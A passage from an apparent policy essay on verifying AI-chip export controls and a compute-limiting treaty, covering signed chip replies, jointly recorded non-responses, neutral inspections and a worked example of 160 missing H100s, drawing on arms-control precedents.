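A log of chip replies from a landmark server would be open to the same objection. Suppose Washington publishes a log showing that 400 registered chips at the data centre outside Beijing have stopped responding. If an American company issued the chips' keys and stores the log on its servers, Beijing can say that Washington made it up. A third country would want to know which parts of the log it could check.

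The signatures are the strongest evidence. A third country can check them years later, and the verifier cannot forge one without a copy of the chip's private key.

The timing is weaker evidence. A landmark server may record that a reply took 6 microseconds, but the chip does not sign that figure and has no way to measure it. Another country can either trust the server's clock or repeat the measurement with its own server.

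A chip that does not reply produces no signature, so a record of missing replies rests only on the verifier's word that it sent a question and received nothing. A dishonest verifier could delete genuine replies or never send the question. This is a problem for a treaty because evidence of cheating consists largely of missing replies, while the replies that nobody can fake are evidence of compliance.

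BIS can tolerate this. American courts accept a company's automatic records if a qualified witness can explain how the company produces them, and the defence can question the witness. A data centre in Malaysia that disputed the meaning of its chips' silence could also invite BIS to count them.

### Recording a silence so that both sides accept it

Under a treaty, the parties would have to record the silence together when it happened. The procedure could go like this:

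1. Each government contributes a random number, and the combination decides which chips the landmark server will question and when.
2. The server sends its question. A recorder belonging to each government copies the question from the cable.
3. Both recorders copy the chip's reply, or continue recording until the deadline has passed.
4. The same evening, each government signs a hash of its recording and gives it to a neutral body.

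If Washington later claims that a chip did not reply, Beijing can produce the signed reply from its own recording. The evening deadline matters because a chip can sign an old question at any time. Without the deadline, Beijing could bring a missing chip back a week later, have it sign last Tuesday's question, and present the reply as proof that the chip had been there all along. The hash shows that the reply was already in the recording on Tuesday night, so Beijing would have had only a few hours to fetch the chip.

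The server also needs a key to sign its measurements. The parties could split it into three shares, one for each government and one for the neutral body, so that any two could produce a signature. Neither government could then forge a record alone or suppress an embarrassing one by refusing to sign, but the arrangement fails if the neutral body sides with one of them.

Both governments should have the raw recordings, not only conclusions drawn from them. The 1991 START I treaty set a precedent by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to broadcast most data from their long-range missile tests without encryption and to hand over the recordings. The intermediate-range treaty had no such rule for cruise missiles. Chip replies reveal less than missile data, although the software measurements in an attestation might reveal something to a rival. The host could lodge a daily hash of the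 recordings and release them only for disputed checks.

### Tests that somebody else can repeat

If a neutral country can repeat a test, it does not have to trust a recording of it. A Swiss inspector, for example, could connect a computer to a chip outside Beijing, send it a new random number and time the reply. A neutral country could also re-run a segment of declared training, but it would have to do so inside a cluster that the host also guarded.

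Even with access to the same chips, the verifier can't measure how much power they drew last month, so the two sides need to record power readings jointly from the start.

Repeating a test also shows only the current state of the chips. If 160 chips spent three months at a secret site and came back the day before the inspector arrived, they would all pass. A tamper-resistant counter like the one in the licensing proposals could show how much work they had done while away.

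In principle, a repeatable test could have addressed the dispute over the 9M729. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. Inspectors from both sides could have measured the fuel tank and engine, or watched a flight. They would have had to pick the missile themselves, since Russia could have prepared one with a smaller tank. They would also have needed a right of access that had lapsed in 2001.

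Neutral testing does not always persuade the accused. In 2018, after Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons collected its own samples and sent them to several independent laboratories, which confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The laboratories did not try to establish who was responsible, and Russia continued to deny that it was. But other countries no longer had to take Britain's word for what the substance was. Negotiators of an AI treaty could hope for about as much. Neutral inspectors could establish that 160 chips were missing, while governments still argued about why.

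### 400 silent chips in Kuala Lumpur

If 400 of the 2,000 H100s in the Kuala Lumpur data centre, filling 50 servers, stopped responding in the same minute, random hardware failures would be an unlikely cause. At the rate Meta saw in training Llama 3, about 13 of the 2,000 chips would fail in two weeks, scattered around the building. One broken network switch could disconnect all 50 servers at once, or someone could have taken them away by lorry.

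The exporter asks what happened, and the operator blames a switch. Two weeks later the chips are still not responding. If the Commerce Department has used its power to require reports, the exporter now has to tell BIS. The exporter also has a red flag, so it must inquire before selling the operator anything else.

BIS asks for the operator's records and, with Malaysia's permission, sends inspectors. They find the broken switch and 30 servers behind it. Each of the 240 chips in those servers signs a fresh number on the spot. The other 20 servers are missing. The operator says it sent them away for repair but can't produce any shipping papers.

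The 160 missing chips are worth about $4.8 million. BIS can now refuse the operator's licence applications and propose it for the Entity List without knowing where the chips are. To fine the operator for an illegal re-export, BIS would need evidence that the chips had left Malaysia, such as a freight record or a signed reply timed from inside China. If the repair story turned out to be false, BIS could fine the operator for the lie without finding the chips. The maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction, here about $9.6 million.

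A prosecutor would also have to show who ordered the removal and that they knew it was illegal. The log of missing replies would be one of many exhibits, and probably less important than the messages between the operator and the buyer.

### The same silence outside Beijing

Now suppose that the 400 chips are among the 10,000 outside Beijing, and that the treaty specifies what happens next. Both governments have recorded that the chips stopped responding, so neither disputes it. The host has 14 days to make repairs. It fixes the switch, and 240 chips start responding again.

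The treaty entitles neutral inspectors to visit on the fifteenth day, with an observer from each government. They find 20 empty places in the racks. The host says that the servers broke and that it scrapped them. The treaty requires it to show broken chips to inspectors before discarding them, so it has broken a procedural rule whether or not its account is true. If it had kept the inspectors out, Baker and colleagues would let the other parties presume something worse.

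The inspectors should report only that 160 registered chips are unaccounted for and that the host failed to present them, not that China trained a forbidden model. At full speed, 160 H100s could do about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, just over 1 per cent of a cap of 10²⁶. The loss would be a substantial smuggling case for BIS but a small matter for the treaty, provided that it doesn't keep happening.

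The treaty could deal with repetition by keeping a running total of unexplained computing. Until the host presented the missing chips, the verifier would assume that they were running at full speed somewhere and add their possible output to the total. Meanwhile, inspectors would check more of the remaining chips. The parties would agree beforehand that a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the cap, counted as a violation. About 6,400 missing chips would reach that total in 90 days. The host could bring the total down at any time by presenting the chips with their keys and counters intact.

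Such a rule would sometimes punish an honest host for sloppy records. It would also let a careful cheat divert a few chips every month and stay under the limit, so the total of missing chips should carry over from one year to the next. Both faults seem more acceptable than having no agreed threshold, which leaves each government to decide during a dispute how much doubt to tolerate.

Washington might also have a secret source who says that the 20 servers are in a particular building in Tianjin. As in 2014, it would have to choose between revealing its source and making an accusation that nobody else can check. A right to request inspections at undeclared sites would let it avoid that choice, because it could name the building without saying how it knew. The host might still guess the source from the address, and the notice period would have to be short to keep the host from emptying the building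 before the inspectors arrived.

The International Atomic Energy Agency tried something close to this with North Korea in 1993. Its board looked at American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got in, but the refusal was public, so other governments could weigh it without having to trust the photographs.
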